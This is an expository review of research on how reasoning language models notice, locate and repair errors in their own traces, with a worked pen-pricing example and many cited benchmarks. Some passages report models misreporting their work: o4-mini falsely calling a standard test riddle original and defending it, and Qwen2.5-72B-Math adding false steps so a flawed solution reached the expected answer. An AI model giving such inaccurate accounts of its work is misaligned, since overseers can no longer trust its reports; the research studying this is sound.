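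Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one. A negative blind spot means that a model corrected errors in its own replies more often than errors in the user's message. A model with a small blind spot can still leave many errors uncorrected. On errors that language models had actually made, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached the right answer in 49.1% of cases when the error was in the user's message and 48.9% when it was in its own reply.

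The 64.5% also does not show how often models in normal use overlook errors they could have corrected. Tsui collected mistakes that models had left uncorrected in their own answers and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these mistakes. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share they could have corrected. Some of the other mistakes may have been beyond the models' knowledge, and the design does not separate those from mistakes the models could have corrected but didn't.

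Reasoning models may still be worse at finding their own errors than those of other models. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could pick out the faulty sections of long traces, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models. But the traces were different, so R1's errors may have been harder for any model to find.

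### Reflections that leave the answer unchanged

Many traces continue long after the model has reached an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how this extra text affects the answer in eight open reasoning models, from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to the full DeepSeek-R1-0528. Each model made 3,427 attempts at problems from five mathematics benchmarks. A language model marked every line that stated a candidate for the final answer, and the researchers defined a reflection as the text between one candidate and the next. Human checkers reviewed 426 of the extracted candidates and accepted about 94%.

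More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Averaged over the benchmarks, accuracy rose by only 1.4 to 3.5 points between the first candidate answer and the final one, although the text after the first candidate took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens. Models also reflected more on easy problems, the opposite of what one would expect if reflection were mainly a response to errors. Qwen3-8B stated 6.9 candidate answers per attempt on MATH-500 and 3.7 on the much harder AIME 2025.

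The 2% figure makes the models look worse at correcting themselves than they are. An attempt with seven candidate answers contains six reflections, and at most one of them is needed to correct the answer. Most first answers are also already right. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's first candidate was wrong in 7.8% of attempts and its final answer in 2.6%, so the share of wrong answers fell by about two thirds. That improvement works out to a success rate of about 1% per reflection. On AIME 2024, the share of wrong answers fell only from 18.3% to 17.9%. Some of the apparent corrections on MATH-500 may be extractor mistakes, since a line wrongly marked as a first answer would look like an error that the model later corrected.

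Reflections also spoiled some right answers. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B got 92.8% of first answers right on the AMC competition problems, but only 90.7% of final ones.

When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, the model used 29.9% fewer tokens but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the later text helps somewhat. They also fine-tuned two models on traces in which the share of examples with a successful correction ranged from none to all. The chance that a right candidate would follow a wrong one did not rise with that share. It stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for the Llama model and between 3.6% and 4.6% for the Qwen model.

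The method also misses corrections that a model makes before it has an answer. If the model in the pen problem reaches 15.56 sets, corrects step 2 and goes on to 60, its first candidate is 60, and the method counts the correction as part of a successful first try.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's count of shifts, or changes of plan, does cover the part of the trace before the first answer. They had GPT-4o label more than a million traces from three kinds of task: mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles out of the way to free a car. For their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time and traces without one 16.44%.

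That comparison exaggerates the harm, because much of the gap reflects where the shifts happened. About 83% of the traces with a shift came from Rush Hour, where the model solved fewer than one puzzle in a thousand whether it changed plan or not. A comparison within mathematics is fairer, and traces with a shift still did worse there, in larger models as well as small ones. Qwen2.5-7B was right in 28.2% of the mathematics traces with a shift and 66.1% of those without one. As with the small model, part of this gap may come from the difficulty of the problems.

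Crosswords seem to be an exception, since Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 20.1% of clues when it changed plan and 9.6% when it did not. But the difference was no longer statistically significant once the clue was controlled for, and another analysis in the same paper gives a gap in the opposite direction. The results for DeepSeek-R1 are also hard to use. The paper gives two rates of shifts for it on MATH-500, at most 0.25% and 4.96%, and puts its accuracy without a shift at only 54.3%. Kang and colleagues measured 98.4% for a later version of R1 on the same benchmark, so the lower figure may be due to the prompt, a length limit or strict answer matching.

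For DeltaBench, He and colleagues had graduates label 1,236 long traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. A reflection counted as useful if it led to the right answer, and about 67.8% did not. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest share of useful reflections, and all three models had a higher share in mathematics than in the other subjects.

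Under this strict definition, a reflection counts as useless even if the model correctly announces an error and fixes it, but then makes another error that leads to a wrong answer. He and colleagues also used automatic tests to select traces likely to contain errors, so their sample has more failures than ordinary use would produce. The 67.8% is therefore not an estimate of how often announced errors are false. It also does not conflict with the much higher share of unproductive reflections in Kang and colleagues' data, because the two studies count different things.

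### Checking a step and calling it wrong

None of these low success rates necessarily shows misdiagnosis, because a model may be rechecking a step that was already right. If it reaches 60 euros, works out a quarter of 180 again and gets 45 again, it has confirmed a right answer and said nothing false. Kim and colleagues quote a DeepSeek-R1 distillation that wrote "Wait, 2023 is 7 multiplied by 17 squared, right?" The line has a revision marker and sounds doubtful, but the equation is correct. A check like this may waste tokens, but it can't be a misdiagnosis, because it doesn't claim that anything was wrong.

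The studies in this section mostly count something other than explicit claims of error. Kou and colleagues count markers, Kang and colleagues count candidate answers, and d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro count changes of plan. The same change in the answer can mean quite different things, depending on whether the text in between only checks the work or says that it is wrong:

| Change in the answer | The text only checks | The text claims an error |
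|---|---|---|
| Right, then the same | Sound check | Harmless false alarm |
| Right, then wrong | Check that introduced an error | Harmful false alarm |
| Wrong, then the same | Missed error | True announcement with no effect |
| Wrong, then a different wrong answer | Failed second attempt | True announcement, failed repair |
| Wrong, then right | Correction without an announcement | True announcement, corrected answer |

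The table treats every correct answer as free of faulty steps, which is usually but not always true. Its last cell also doesn't show whether the step the model identified as wrong was the faulty one.

In case (d) of the pen problem, the model correctly announces a mistake but still answers 62.22. The closest match in the data is Kang and colleagues' class of reflections that go from a wrong answer to the same wrong answer, which they group with confirmed right answers as "confirmatory". But this class also includes rechecks in which the model wrongly approved its work, which are missed errors with no announcement. The size of the class is therefore only an upper limit on how many reflections fit case (d).

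Case (d) can occur more often on hard problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave a wrong final answer in 64.6% of its attempts at AIME 2025, after stating about three candidate answers per attempt. Some of the useless reflections in DeltaBench are probably also examples of case (d). The shifts in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro fit less well, because a shift requires a change of plan after the cue, even if the answer stays wrong.

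The rate of actual false alarms is probably also lower than the 25.4% in Kou and colleagues' test, since some of those markers only introduce a question or restate a result. On one problem that OLMo-3 solved both before and after reinforcement learning, the earlier model wrote "wait" 10 times and the final one 36 times. The earlier model's uses include "Wait, that can't be right.", which claims an error. The final model's include "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which is true and claims no error. Counting false alarms properly would require reading what follows each marker, keeping only the sentences that claim an error, and comparing those with a trace whose errors are already known.

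## Whether the model names the right step

A model can be right that it has made a mistake but name the wrong step. In case (b) of the pen problem, for example, it names the subtraction, which is correct, when the mistake is in the division. Most of the evidence on this kind of error comes from tests in which researchers show a model a finished trace and ask it to find the first wrong step.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this kind. It introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 traces written by Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn on five simple tasks, such as sorting words and tracking objects that change hands. In one trace, the model sorts four words alphabetically but leaves out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. Mistakes like this are hard to dispute, and the human annotators, who labelled four of the five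 tasks, agreed on them almost perfectly.

The five models in the test were still bad at locating the mistakes. GPT-4 did best, giving the right answer (the exact step, or "no mistake") for 52.9% of the traces. PaLM 2 Unicorn, the only model checking its own traces, got at most 24.7% right. Asking about every step separately also made the models much worse at recognising traces with no mistake. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra question gives the model another chance to raise a false alarm.

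They then supplied the location themselves. They cut PaLM 2's trace just before the labelled mistake, had the model write a different step there, and let it finish. As a control, they did the same from a randomly chosen step. The table gives the share of wrong answers that became right:

| Task | Restart at the labelled mistake | Restart at a random step |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% |
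| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Restarting at the right place fixed 1.7 to 3.5 times as many answers, although a restart from anywhere helped somewhat. The paper's title says that models can correct errors once they have the location, but in this experiment PaLM 2 was given no diagnosis of the error and only restarted from a good place. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* that continuing from a correct beginning takes only the abilities the model needed to write the original solution.

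### Asking a model where it went wrong

Samanta and colleagues tested whether newer models can find the error themselves. They used eight open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS families, with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, on questions in mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning. In the main experiment, they used the answer key to select the attempts with wrong answers, so every trace contained an error.

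The models wrote two kinds of trace. For the first, the prompt asked for one observation, calculation or deduction at a time, and the researchers numbered these thoughts. The model later gave the number of the first wrong one. For the second, the model wrote an ordinary continuous solution and later had to quote the passage where it went wrong. In both cases, a program then cut the trace just before the reported error, and the model continued from there. If the new answer was also wrong, the cycle repeated.

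Samanta and colleagues had no human labels to compare the answers with, so they used three stronger models (Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini) to locate the first error in each trace. For the numbered thoughts, all three picked the same step in 51% of cases and were within one step of each other in 74%. Where they differed, Samanta and colleagues took the earliest step as the reference. This biases the reference towards the start of the trace, because one model that wrongly flags an early step is enough to set the label. Samanta and colleagues recommend using the scores to compare the two kinds of trace, not as absolute accuracies.

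Their main measure is the clean prefix, which means that the part of the trace kept after the cut does not contain the first error, according to the reference. With numbered thoughts, most models left a clean prefix in 60% to 80% of cases, compared with 30% to 45% for ordinary traces. In ordinary traces, the models picked a passage that came too late in 58.3% of cases, even though the researchers allowed a margin of a tenth of the solution's length. Smaller models also tended to pick a passage that came too late when the thoughts were numbered.

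Part of the difference between the two formats may come from quoting errors. A model that misquotes its own text by a few characters gives no usable location, and only 33.5% of the ordinary traces had a usable location from both the model and the reference. The three stronger models also agreed less often about these traces. The experiment therefore shows that the step a model means is easier to identify when its steps are numbered, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

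When a model names a step that comes after the real mistake, it is less likely to fix the answer, because the mistake stays in the text from which it continues. In one example, the model had to solve a physics problem about particles that decay on their way to a detector. A third of them survive at a Lorentz factor of 20 (a measure of how close they are to the speed of light), and the task was to find the factor at which two thirds would survive. The model set up an inequality the wrong way round at step 6 and reached a factor of about 40 at step 10. It first named step 10 as the error, restarted from there and got the same wrong answer. On the next round it named step 6, switched to the law of exponential decay and got the right answer, about 54.

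Across the experiment, restarting from a clean prefix was two to four times as likely to produce the right answer as restarting from a prefix that still contained the error. The gap was only about 5 percentage points, which implies that even clean restarts succeeded roughly 10% of the time or less. The method reaches a much higher overall success rate because it can repeat the cycle many times. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of locating the error, since mistakes in easy problems could be both easier to find and easier to repair. Tyen and colleagues' control avoids this bias by comparing restarts on the same traces.

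### A clean prefix from a false diagnosis

The clean-prefix rate is not a measure of diagnostic accuracy. If a model blames a step before the true error, the prefix is clean and the answer counts as a success, but the diagnosis is false. In the pen problem, where the mistake is at step 2, the possible answers would score like this:

| Step the model blames | Steps it keeps | Clean prefix? | Right step? |
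|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (180 pens) | None | Yes | No |
| 2 (40 defective) | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 (140 to sell) | 1 and 2 | No | No |
| 4 (15.56 sets) | 1 to 3 | No | No |

Incorrectly identifying step 1 as the error adds little work, because the model only has to multiply 12 by 15 again before it retries the division. That is a good outcome for someone who only wants the right answer, but a reader who wants to know what went wrong would wrongly conclude that 12 × 15 is not 180.

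A model that always named step 1 as the error would have a clean prefix every time without reading the trace. Samanta and colleagues checked for this and found that the larger models' answers clustered around the reference step and often matched it exactly, so these models were doing more than picking early steps. Still, the 60% to 80% includes every answer that was too early, so the share of answers that named the right step must be lower.

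A model can also score well on exact matches by always guessing the same step. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) collects runs in which AI agents carry out scientific tasks. Of the 116 runs with at least one error, 68.1% had their first error at the first step. Always blaming the first step would therefore score 68.1%, compared with about 7% for a random guess. The high figure is partly due to how the researchers set up the runs, but it shows that a location score means little without comparing it to the best fixed guess.

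In one of Samanta and colleagues' examples, the model seems to have misdiagnosed its error and still corrected it. The task is to find the number of games in a table tennis tournament where everyone plays everyone else once. There are twice as many right-handed players as left-handed ones, and the left-handers win 40% more games than the right-handers. The model's first attempt arrived at 8 left-handers and 276 games. This fits the equations but is impossible, because the left-handers would need 161 wins and could have at most 156 (28 in games among themselves and 128 against the 16 right-handers).

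When asked for the error, the model named step 1, on the grounds that it had confused games won with games played. But those totals are equal, because each game has exactly one winner, and the second attempt used the same equation. The second attempt succeeded because it tried 3 left-handers, which gives 36 games. The actual error was accepting the number 8 without checking whether the wins were possible, although Samanta and colleagues place it in the setup at step 1.

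The measure also does not account for the reason a model gives. In an algebra problem, the model had to evaluate 4x − 23 at x = −8 and got −59 instead of −55. It then attributed the error to its method, writing that it should have compared coefficients. Substituting a value for x is a valid method here, and the only error was in the arithmetic. The second method happened to avoid the slip, and the model got the right answer.

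### Why the blame tends to fall late

The bias towards late steps persists even when the prompt warns against it. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), mostly the same group used self-location to train models. After a failed attempt, the model names its first wrong step, restarts several times from just before it, and learns from the continuations that succeed. The prompt tells the model that its answer is wrong and that an error can look fine for several steps before it surfaces, then asks for the step where the reasoning went off course.

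Samanta and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B in this way on programming problems, then checked the error locations it gave against those from Claude Opus 4.5. The traces averaged about 17 steps, and about half of the model's locations were still too late. At least one of four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the prefix was free of errors, compared with 16.3% when it contained an error. The training rewarded only the continuations, so it did not directly reward naming the right step.

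The locations were still useful for training. The model reached a given level of performance two to three times faster than one that restarted from random steps. But the random restarts were spread evenly, while the model mostly chose steps in the early and middle parts of the trace, so some of the advantage may have come simply from restarting fairly early.

Wang and colleagues argue that one reason models blame a step that is too late is that a mistake may only become visible some steps after it enters the trace. The type of mistake also matters. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) asked six models to find the first wrong step in 1,002 faulty solutions to school word problems, none of which the models had written. The best model found it in 54.9% of cases, or 64.1% when it was also given a correct solution. A random guess would have been right 18.3% of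 the time.

When the models misplaced a calculation error, their guesses were about as likely to be too early as too late. When the error was a misreading of the question, they placed it much later than it occurred. This makes sense because a calculation error can be found by checking the line it is on, but the lines after a misreading can each follow correctly from the one before. If the share of defective pens in the pen trace were misread as a third, 180 / 3 = 60 would still be correct arithmetic.

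Srivatsa and colleagues also found that a model's ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to its ability to find the error in someone else's solution. When they gave Qwen2.5-72B-Math a correct solution and asked it to repair the faulty one, keeping to the original approach, it often left the first error in place and added new false steps further down so that the final answer matched. In one such case, the model could do the faulty step correctly when it solved the problem by itself.

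When a model reviews its own work, the misunderstanding that caused a mistake could also affect the review. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) suggest this in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* after an experiment with a guessing game. Llama 3.1 8B asks yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden object and, after each answer, rules out the candidates that it thinks don't fit. If it mistakenly rules out the right object, it may not find out until several questions later, when its guess turns out to be wrong.

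At that point, Morosini and colleagues had the model rank its earlier decisions by how likely they were to be at fault. A separate program checked them in that order and removed the faulty ones, and the game continued. Reaching the right object took 21.2 more turns on average with the model's ranking, compared with 12.5 with a ranking from Loci, the researchers' own method. Loci considers every object that could still be the answer and calculates which earlier decisions would have been wrong if it were. In another run of the same game, checking the decisions in random order took 21.9 turns, so the model seems to have diagnosed its own errors hardly better than chance.

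The experiment does not establish why. Llama 3.1 8B may share its earlier misreading when it looks back, as Morosini and colleagues propose, or it may just be a small model that is bad at this kind of diagnosis. One test would be to give the same failed games to a different model of similar ability, which should do better if the cause is a shared misreading. An earlier finding also suggests a shared misreading: DeepSeek-R1 was worse at finding errors in its own traces than in those of other models, although the traces differed. But a shared misreading can't fully explain why models blame steps that come too late, because the models in Srivatsa and colleagues' study also placed misreadings too late in solutions they had not written.

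### Diagnoses that nobody asked for

In all of these tests, someone asks for a diagnosis after the answer is complete. A reasoning model that writes in its trace that step 2 is wrong does so unprompted, usually before it has finished the problem, and without being told that there is anything to find.

That last difference matters a great deal. In their main experiment, Samanta and colleagues used an answer key to select only wrong answers. (They say the model was told that its answer was wrong, although the prompt they print allows it to reply that the reasoning is correct.) When the models judged their own answers instead, a single check flagged 68.3% of the wrong answers but also 33.1% of the right ones. If half of a model's answers were right, about a third of the flagged traces would have a right answer, and any step the model blamed in them would usually be sound. Even a model that could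 locate every real error would therefore name the right step in only about two thirds of the flagged traces.

A model that volunteers a diagnosis also has less text to go on. In the tests, the model has the whole trace, including any absurd result at the end. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, models named the right step less often when they were not shown the later ones. But a model that breaks off early has fewer steps to choose from. If it stops immediately after step 2 of the pen problem, it can't name step 3. It risks naming too late a step mainly when it reaches 15.56 sets before it detects a problem, because two steps that added no error then lie between the mistake and the point where it stopped.

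Diagnoses that a model volunteers in its trace could even be more accurate than the answers in these tests. A model that is asked for its first error has to name a step even if it would never have noticed a problem by itself. Volunteered diagnoses presumably concern errors that the model finds easier to notice, and the model can also write "I made a mistake somewhere" without naming a step. The rates from prompted tests therefore can't be used as estimates for volunteered diagnoses, and it isn't clear whether they would be too high or too low.

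No study seems to have checked whether the steps that models flag as wrong without being asked are the ones where they erred, though one may exist. The closest is probably *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), which studies confidence tags that models attach to their steps. Claude Opus 5.5 found the first error in each solution from a copy without the tags, so the tags couldn't influence its verdict. The step with the error can be compared with a step the model tagged as low-confidence, although a model that uses such a tag is only expressing doubt, not claiming that the step is wrong.

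There also seem to be no published scores for how well the strongest models of late 2026 locate errors in their own reasoning. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* contains runs by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, but it reports location scores only for fixed rules and random guesses. The physics study covers solutions by similarly recent models, but its scores come from models judging finished solutions. In Samanta and colleagues' experiment, larger models were more precise than smaller ones, which is a reason to expect stronger models to do better. But the errors that remain in a stronger model's work are probably harder to find, so its score on its own traces may not rise as fast as its ability.

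Researchers could get the missing figures by planting errors, since they would then know where each error was. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) already uses a suitable set-up. The researchers changed one step in a correct solution, cut off everything after it and made the model continue, without asking it to check anything. The model corrected the planted error in 27% of the continuations. Where it also named a step as wrong, a reader could compare that step with the one they had changed.

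## Right repairs with wrong diagnoses, and the reverse

A model that names the right step can still be wrong about the kind of fault and the fix, which are the third and fourth claims in a diagnosis. The final answer is not a reliable test of either claim, because a model can reach the right answer without understanding its mistake, or understand the mistake and still answer wrongly.

Even when a model names the right kind of fault, it may be doing little better than guessing. *LEDGE* (2026) covers models that check and edit generated images. Before fine-tuning, the checking model identified the exact fault in 33.3% of faulty images. A rule that ignored the image and always gave the most common fault for that type of prompt scored 49.1%. The researchers chose the rule using the same images they scored it on, which raises its score, but a checker that can see the image should still do better.

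### How a wrong diagnosis can end in a right answer

In case (b) of the pen problem, the model attributes its error to the subtraction at step 3, writes 135 and gets 60. With 40 defective pens, a correct subtraction would not give 135, so the model must have recalculated the number of good pens. Recalculating this way can remove a mistake without identifying it. In a wholesale repair, the model rewrites everything from an early point, which removes the faulty line along with the correct ones.

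Redoing the whole solution corrects an error only if the new attempt avoids it, but it often will. Li, Song and colleagues found that models repeat few of their errors consistently. A model that starts again after a slip therefore has a good chance of success, even if its diagnosis is wrong. But a model that misread the question is more likely to misread it again.

In case (c), the mistake remains, but rounding 15.56 down to 15 compensates for it. This can happen whenever a question needs only a coarse answer. In one of the physics questions used by Yeadon and colleagues, the model had to count how many eigenvalues of an equation lie below 14. It wrote that the non-zero eigenvalues come in identical pairs. The two relevant ones actually differ (about 11.79 and 11.85), but both are below 14, so the count was right. This was a first attempt, not a repair, but a false repair could pass a check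 of the answer in the same way.

A repair at the wrong step can also leave the original error in the text, where it may lead to another mistake later. In case (b), step 2 still says there are 40 defective pens, which does no harm because nothing after step 3 uses that number. If the problem also asked what it costs to dispose of the defective pens at 1 euro each, the model might well answer 40 euros instead of 45.

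In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues tested this by correcting errors in Qwen3-8B's traces while the model was still writing. When they corrected a later error but left the earlier one that had led to it, the earlier one produced at least one new error soon afterwards in 84.2% of cases. When they corrected the first error in a chain, the chain ended up with 58% fewer errors than in an uncorrected copy of the run. The second result is stronger evidence, because the 84.2% figure has no comparison with runs where the later error was left in place.

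### Blame and recovery in a system with a memory

*MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of diagnosis and repair, but in a different kind of system, an assistant that talks with a user over many sessions and keeps notes in a separate memory. A model writes each turn of the conversation into a record and merges it with older records where they overlap. When the user asks a question, the system retrieves a few records and the model answers from them. A wrong answer can start at any of these four stages, called Write, Update, Retrieve and Answer.

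Self-diagnosis here means that the same model goes back through the memory and names the stage where a fact it needed was lost or altered. It looks for the fact in the retrieved records, then in other records, and then in earlier versions of records. If the fact is in none of these places, or is wrong in every version, the model names Write as the stage. The system then makes the repair for the named stage, such as running a new search or writing a new record from the original conversation.

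In one conversation, the assistant said that a warehouse near an airport can cut lead times by 20–40%. The researchers changed the record to read "a significant amount", and the model gave that as its answer. The model's own reflection detected no error because the answer matched the record. A separate check detected that the figure was missing from the record, and the system rewrote the record from the original turn.

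The researchers planted errors of several kinds and collected 247 wrong answers whose source they therefore knew. Qwen3-VL-30B had up to five rounds to correct each one. It had no feedback in the first round, and from the second round on it learned only that its earlier answers were wrong. The table gives the three most common kinds of error:

| Planted error | Right stage named in some round | Right answer recovered |
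|---|---|---|
| Retrieval miss (the system does not retrieve the record) | 71% | 69% |
| Omission (the record lacks the fact) | 68% | 30% |
| Distortion (the record has a wrong value) | 57% | 67% |
| All 247 failures | 67% | 62% |

In at least 10% of the distortions, the model must have reached the right answer without ever naming the right stage. In at least 38% of the omissions, it must have named the right stage without ever reaching the right answer. Judging by how often planted errors led to wrong answers, there were only about 60 distortions and 35 omissions, so these minimums amount to around six and 13 cases.

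The scoring also affects the comparison. A failure counts as located if the model named the right stage in any round, so a model that blamed each of the four stages in turn would eventually name the right one. But a run stops as soon as the answer is right, so a model that makes a lucky repair early has no later chance to name the source. Naming the Write stage is also less specific than naming the faulty record, which may be one reason so few omissions were recovered. The model can rewrite the wrong record, or rewrite the right one and leave the fact out again.

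The model's diagnoses shifted to an earlier stage over the rounds. In the first round, the model found nothing wrong in a third of the failures. In rounds two to four, it blamed Answer, the last stage, in about 60% of its diagnoses. Write became the most common diagnosis only in round five, at 44%. The model may have learned something from its failed repairs, but it could also have reached Write by elimination. Only 98 of the 247 failures reached round five, all of them cases that earlier repairs had not fixed, so the mix of true sources had probably changed too.

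An earlier version of the system told the model that its answer was wrong, showed it the whole history of the relevant records and asked for one diagnosis. On 215 failures, 74% of the first diagnoses placed the error in Answer. The repairs that followed recovered 32% of the failures (excluding yes/no questions), compared with 31% for answering again step by step. The diagnoses therefore added almost nothing, although a reader who saw only the recoveries might have credited the diagnoses. A version that checked one stage at a time recovered 60%.

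These figures may not carry over to a single reasoning trace. The memory system has only four stages to blame, while a trace may have hundreds of steps. The memory system also keeps old versions of its records, so the model can compare a fact before and after a change. Its diagnosis determines the repair by design, because blaming Write makes the system rewrite a record. In a trace, the model may state a diagnosis and then make a repair that doesn't follow from it. But it has the advantage of usually keeping the full question in view, whereas the memory system has to return to the original conversation to recover a fact that its records have lost.

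### Second attempts that repeat the fault

In the memory experiment, the model is told that it was wrong but has to find out why. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, studied what happens after a model writes an explanation of its failure. They asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to write items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions that each have a wrong answer that seems obvious. In a well-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

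Each model had to write four items without copying existing ones from the test. An item failed if any of three language models judging it found a violation. The model then explained its failures, wrote advice for itself and tried again. The share of valid items rose from 23.0% to 44.1%.

Among the second attempts that failed, 85.4% had the same type of fault as the first. Because a few types of fault were very common, 74.7% would have matched even if the faults in the failed second attempts had been drawn at random from the observed mix. The models therefore repeated their faults about 11 percentage points more often than chance predicts.

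Weatherhead and colleagues argue that most of the gain came from having a second chance. A simple calculation partly supports this. If every retry had the same 23.0% chance of success as a first attempt, the final success rate would be about 41%, close to the 44.1% observed. When models had to invent items, the rate rose from 17.2% to 28.1%, slightly below the 31% expected from fresh draws, so retrying alone could explain all of that gain. But when they had to find existing trick questions that were not on the test, it rose from 28.9% to 60.2%, well above the expected 49%. The calculation assumes that failed items were no harder to replace than the others. If they were harder, it understates the effect of reflection.

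Retries without advice did about as well as retries with keywords or step-by-step instructions. Retries with a written explanation did somewhat better on average, but the difference was not significant for six of the eight models.

In one session, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that double in area every day. It wrote that the riddle was widely shared and not part of the test, although it is a standard item on it. On its second attempt, it defended this choice and gave the riddle again. The model could state the rule against copying, but it was wrong about whether the riddle broke it. The study did not grade the explanations, so in most cases a repeated fault could mean either that the model misdiagnosed the error or that it did not act on a correct diagnosis. The automatic judges also agreed only moderately with human ones.

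### Symptoms and causes

"This result is impossible" and "I divided 180 by 4 wrongly" both report an error, but only the second gives a cause. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) separates these kinds of reflection in traces from open reasoning models. Its classes include self-monitoring, which covers checks for errors or inconsistencies, and causal attribution, which covers statements about why something went wrong.

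In one example, DeepSeek-R1 identified a symptom of its error and then the cause, which was its misuse of a drawing. It was working on a geometry problem that gave a quadrilateral an area of 288, but it found that the triangle containing the quadrilateral had an area of only 81 according to the coordinates, which is a contradiction. It then wrote that the coordinates came from the code for the drawing and did not match the scale of the problem, and it started again without them.

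When DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after giving an answer, it corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing their format. QwQ, another open reasoning model, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

Chen, Wu and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of the two models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace just after the first wrong answer, then used instructions and examples to have the model reflect on what had caused the failure, what would have happened under a different choice and how to change its strategy. The model reached the right answer in 43 of the 62 cases (69%).

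The effect is large, but the experiment does not show that better diagnoses produced it. Chen, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not isolate the effect of each kind of reflection. It also had no group of traces in which the model simply tried again, and models sometimes succeed on a second attempt. A fair control would use the same 62 traces with an instruction of similar length to write a fresh solution without giving a cause for the error. Checking the causes the models gave in the 43 successes would also help, since some may have been wrong.

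Jiang, Dong and colleagues offer a way to measure how far a reflection gets from symptom to cause. For each reflection, a stronger model writes the shortest ordered list of steps that leads to a correct fix. A judge then counts how many of these the reflection completes, starting from the first and without skipping any:

depth = steps completed / steps in the list

For the pen problem, the list might be:

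1. 15.56 sets is impossible.
2. The number of good pens, 140, is wrong.
3. It is wrong because a quarter of 180 is 45, not 40.
4. The later steps have to be redone with 45.

A model that writes only that 15.56 sets can't be right has a depth of 1/4. In case (b), the model also recognises that 140 is wrong but attributes the error to the subtraction, so its depth is 2/4 even though its answer is right. In case (a), the depth is 4/4. The order rule could penalise a model that goes straight to the division without mentioning the absurd result, unless the judge treats the first steps as implied.

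Reasoning models often write several complete solutions to one problem. In Qwen3-8B's traces, depth fell by 82.1% between the first solution and the last, so later reflections stopped much closer to the symptom. The later solutions may contain different errors that are harder to explain, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the model became worse at diagnosis. The measure also depends on the stronger model's account of the error, which may be wrong.

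### Right diagnoses that lead to no repair

A model can also have a correct diagnosis and fail to use it. Jiang, Dong and colleagues inserted prompts into Qwen3-8B's traces that pointed out an early error. During the first solution, the model corrected the error in 67.1% of cases. In another 32.4% it made what they call a fake correction, in which it edited the text but continued with the faulty reasoning. In later solutions, it made fake corrections in 64.2% of cases and left the error unchanged in 31.1%.

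More detailed diagnoses help models correct their answers, but some errors remain. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini explain to other models what was wrong with their answers. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and, where available, a full solution, but a filter kept it from revealing the answer. The models could try again up to ten times. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with these explanations, 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

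Even so, every model stayed below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the accurate feedback. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues used another language model to sort the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had wrong after ten rounds. Between 62.8% and 100% of these were attributed to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback, depending on the benchmark and on whether Claude used extended thinking. Human annotators agreed with the sorting in 96% of the cases they checked. The 100% figures come from small benchmarks with few unsolved problems, and the sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often good feedback works.

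A model may fail to repair an error because no repair is possible. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, therefore established beforehand which errors had a fix. They studied AI agents that use software tools, for example to change a customer's phone settings. They collected 129 errors from the agents' own attempts, such as enabling roaming on the wrong line, and restored the software to its state just after each one. They corrected 57 of these errors using only permitted actions and proved that 15 had no fix. Whether the rest could be fixed remained uncertain.

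Twelve models then continued from these points with different amounts of help. The table shows how often they corrected the error, across all the errors each model faced:

| What the agent learns | All 12 models | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 21% |
| An earlier action was a mistake | 2% | 21% |
| Which action it was | 2% | 27% |
| What the action changed and how to repair it | 11% | 43% |

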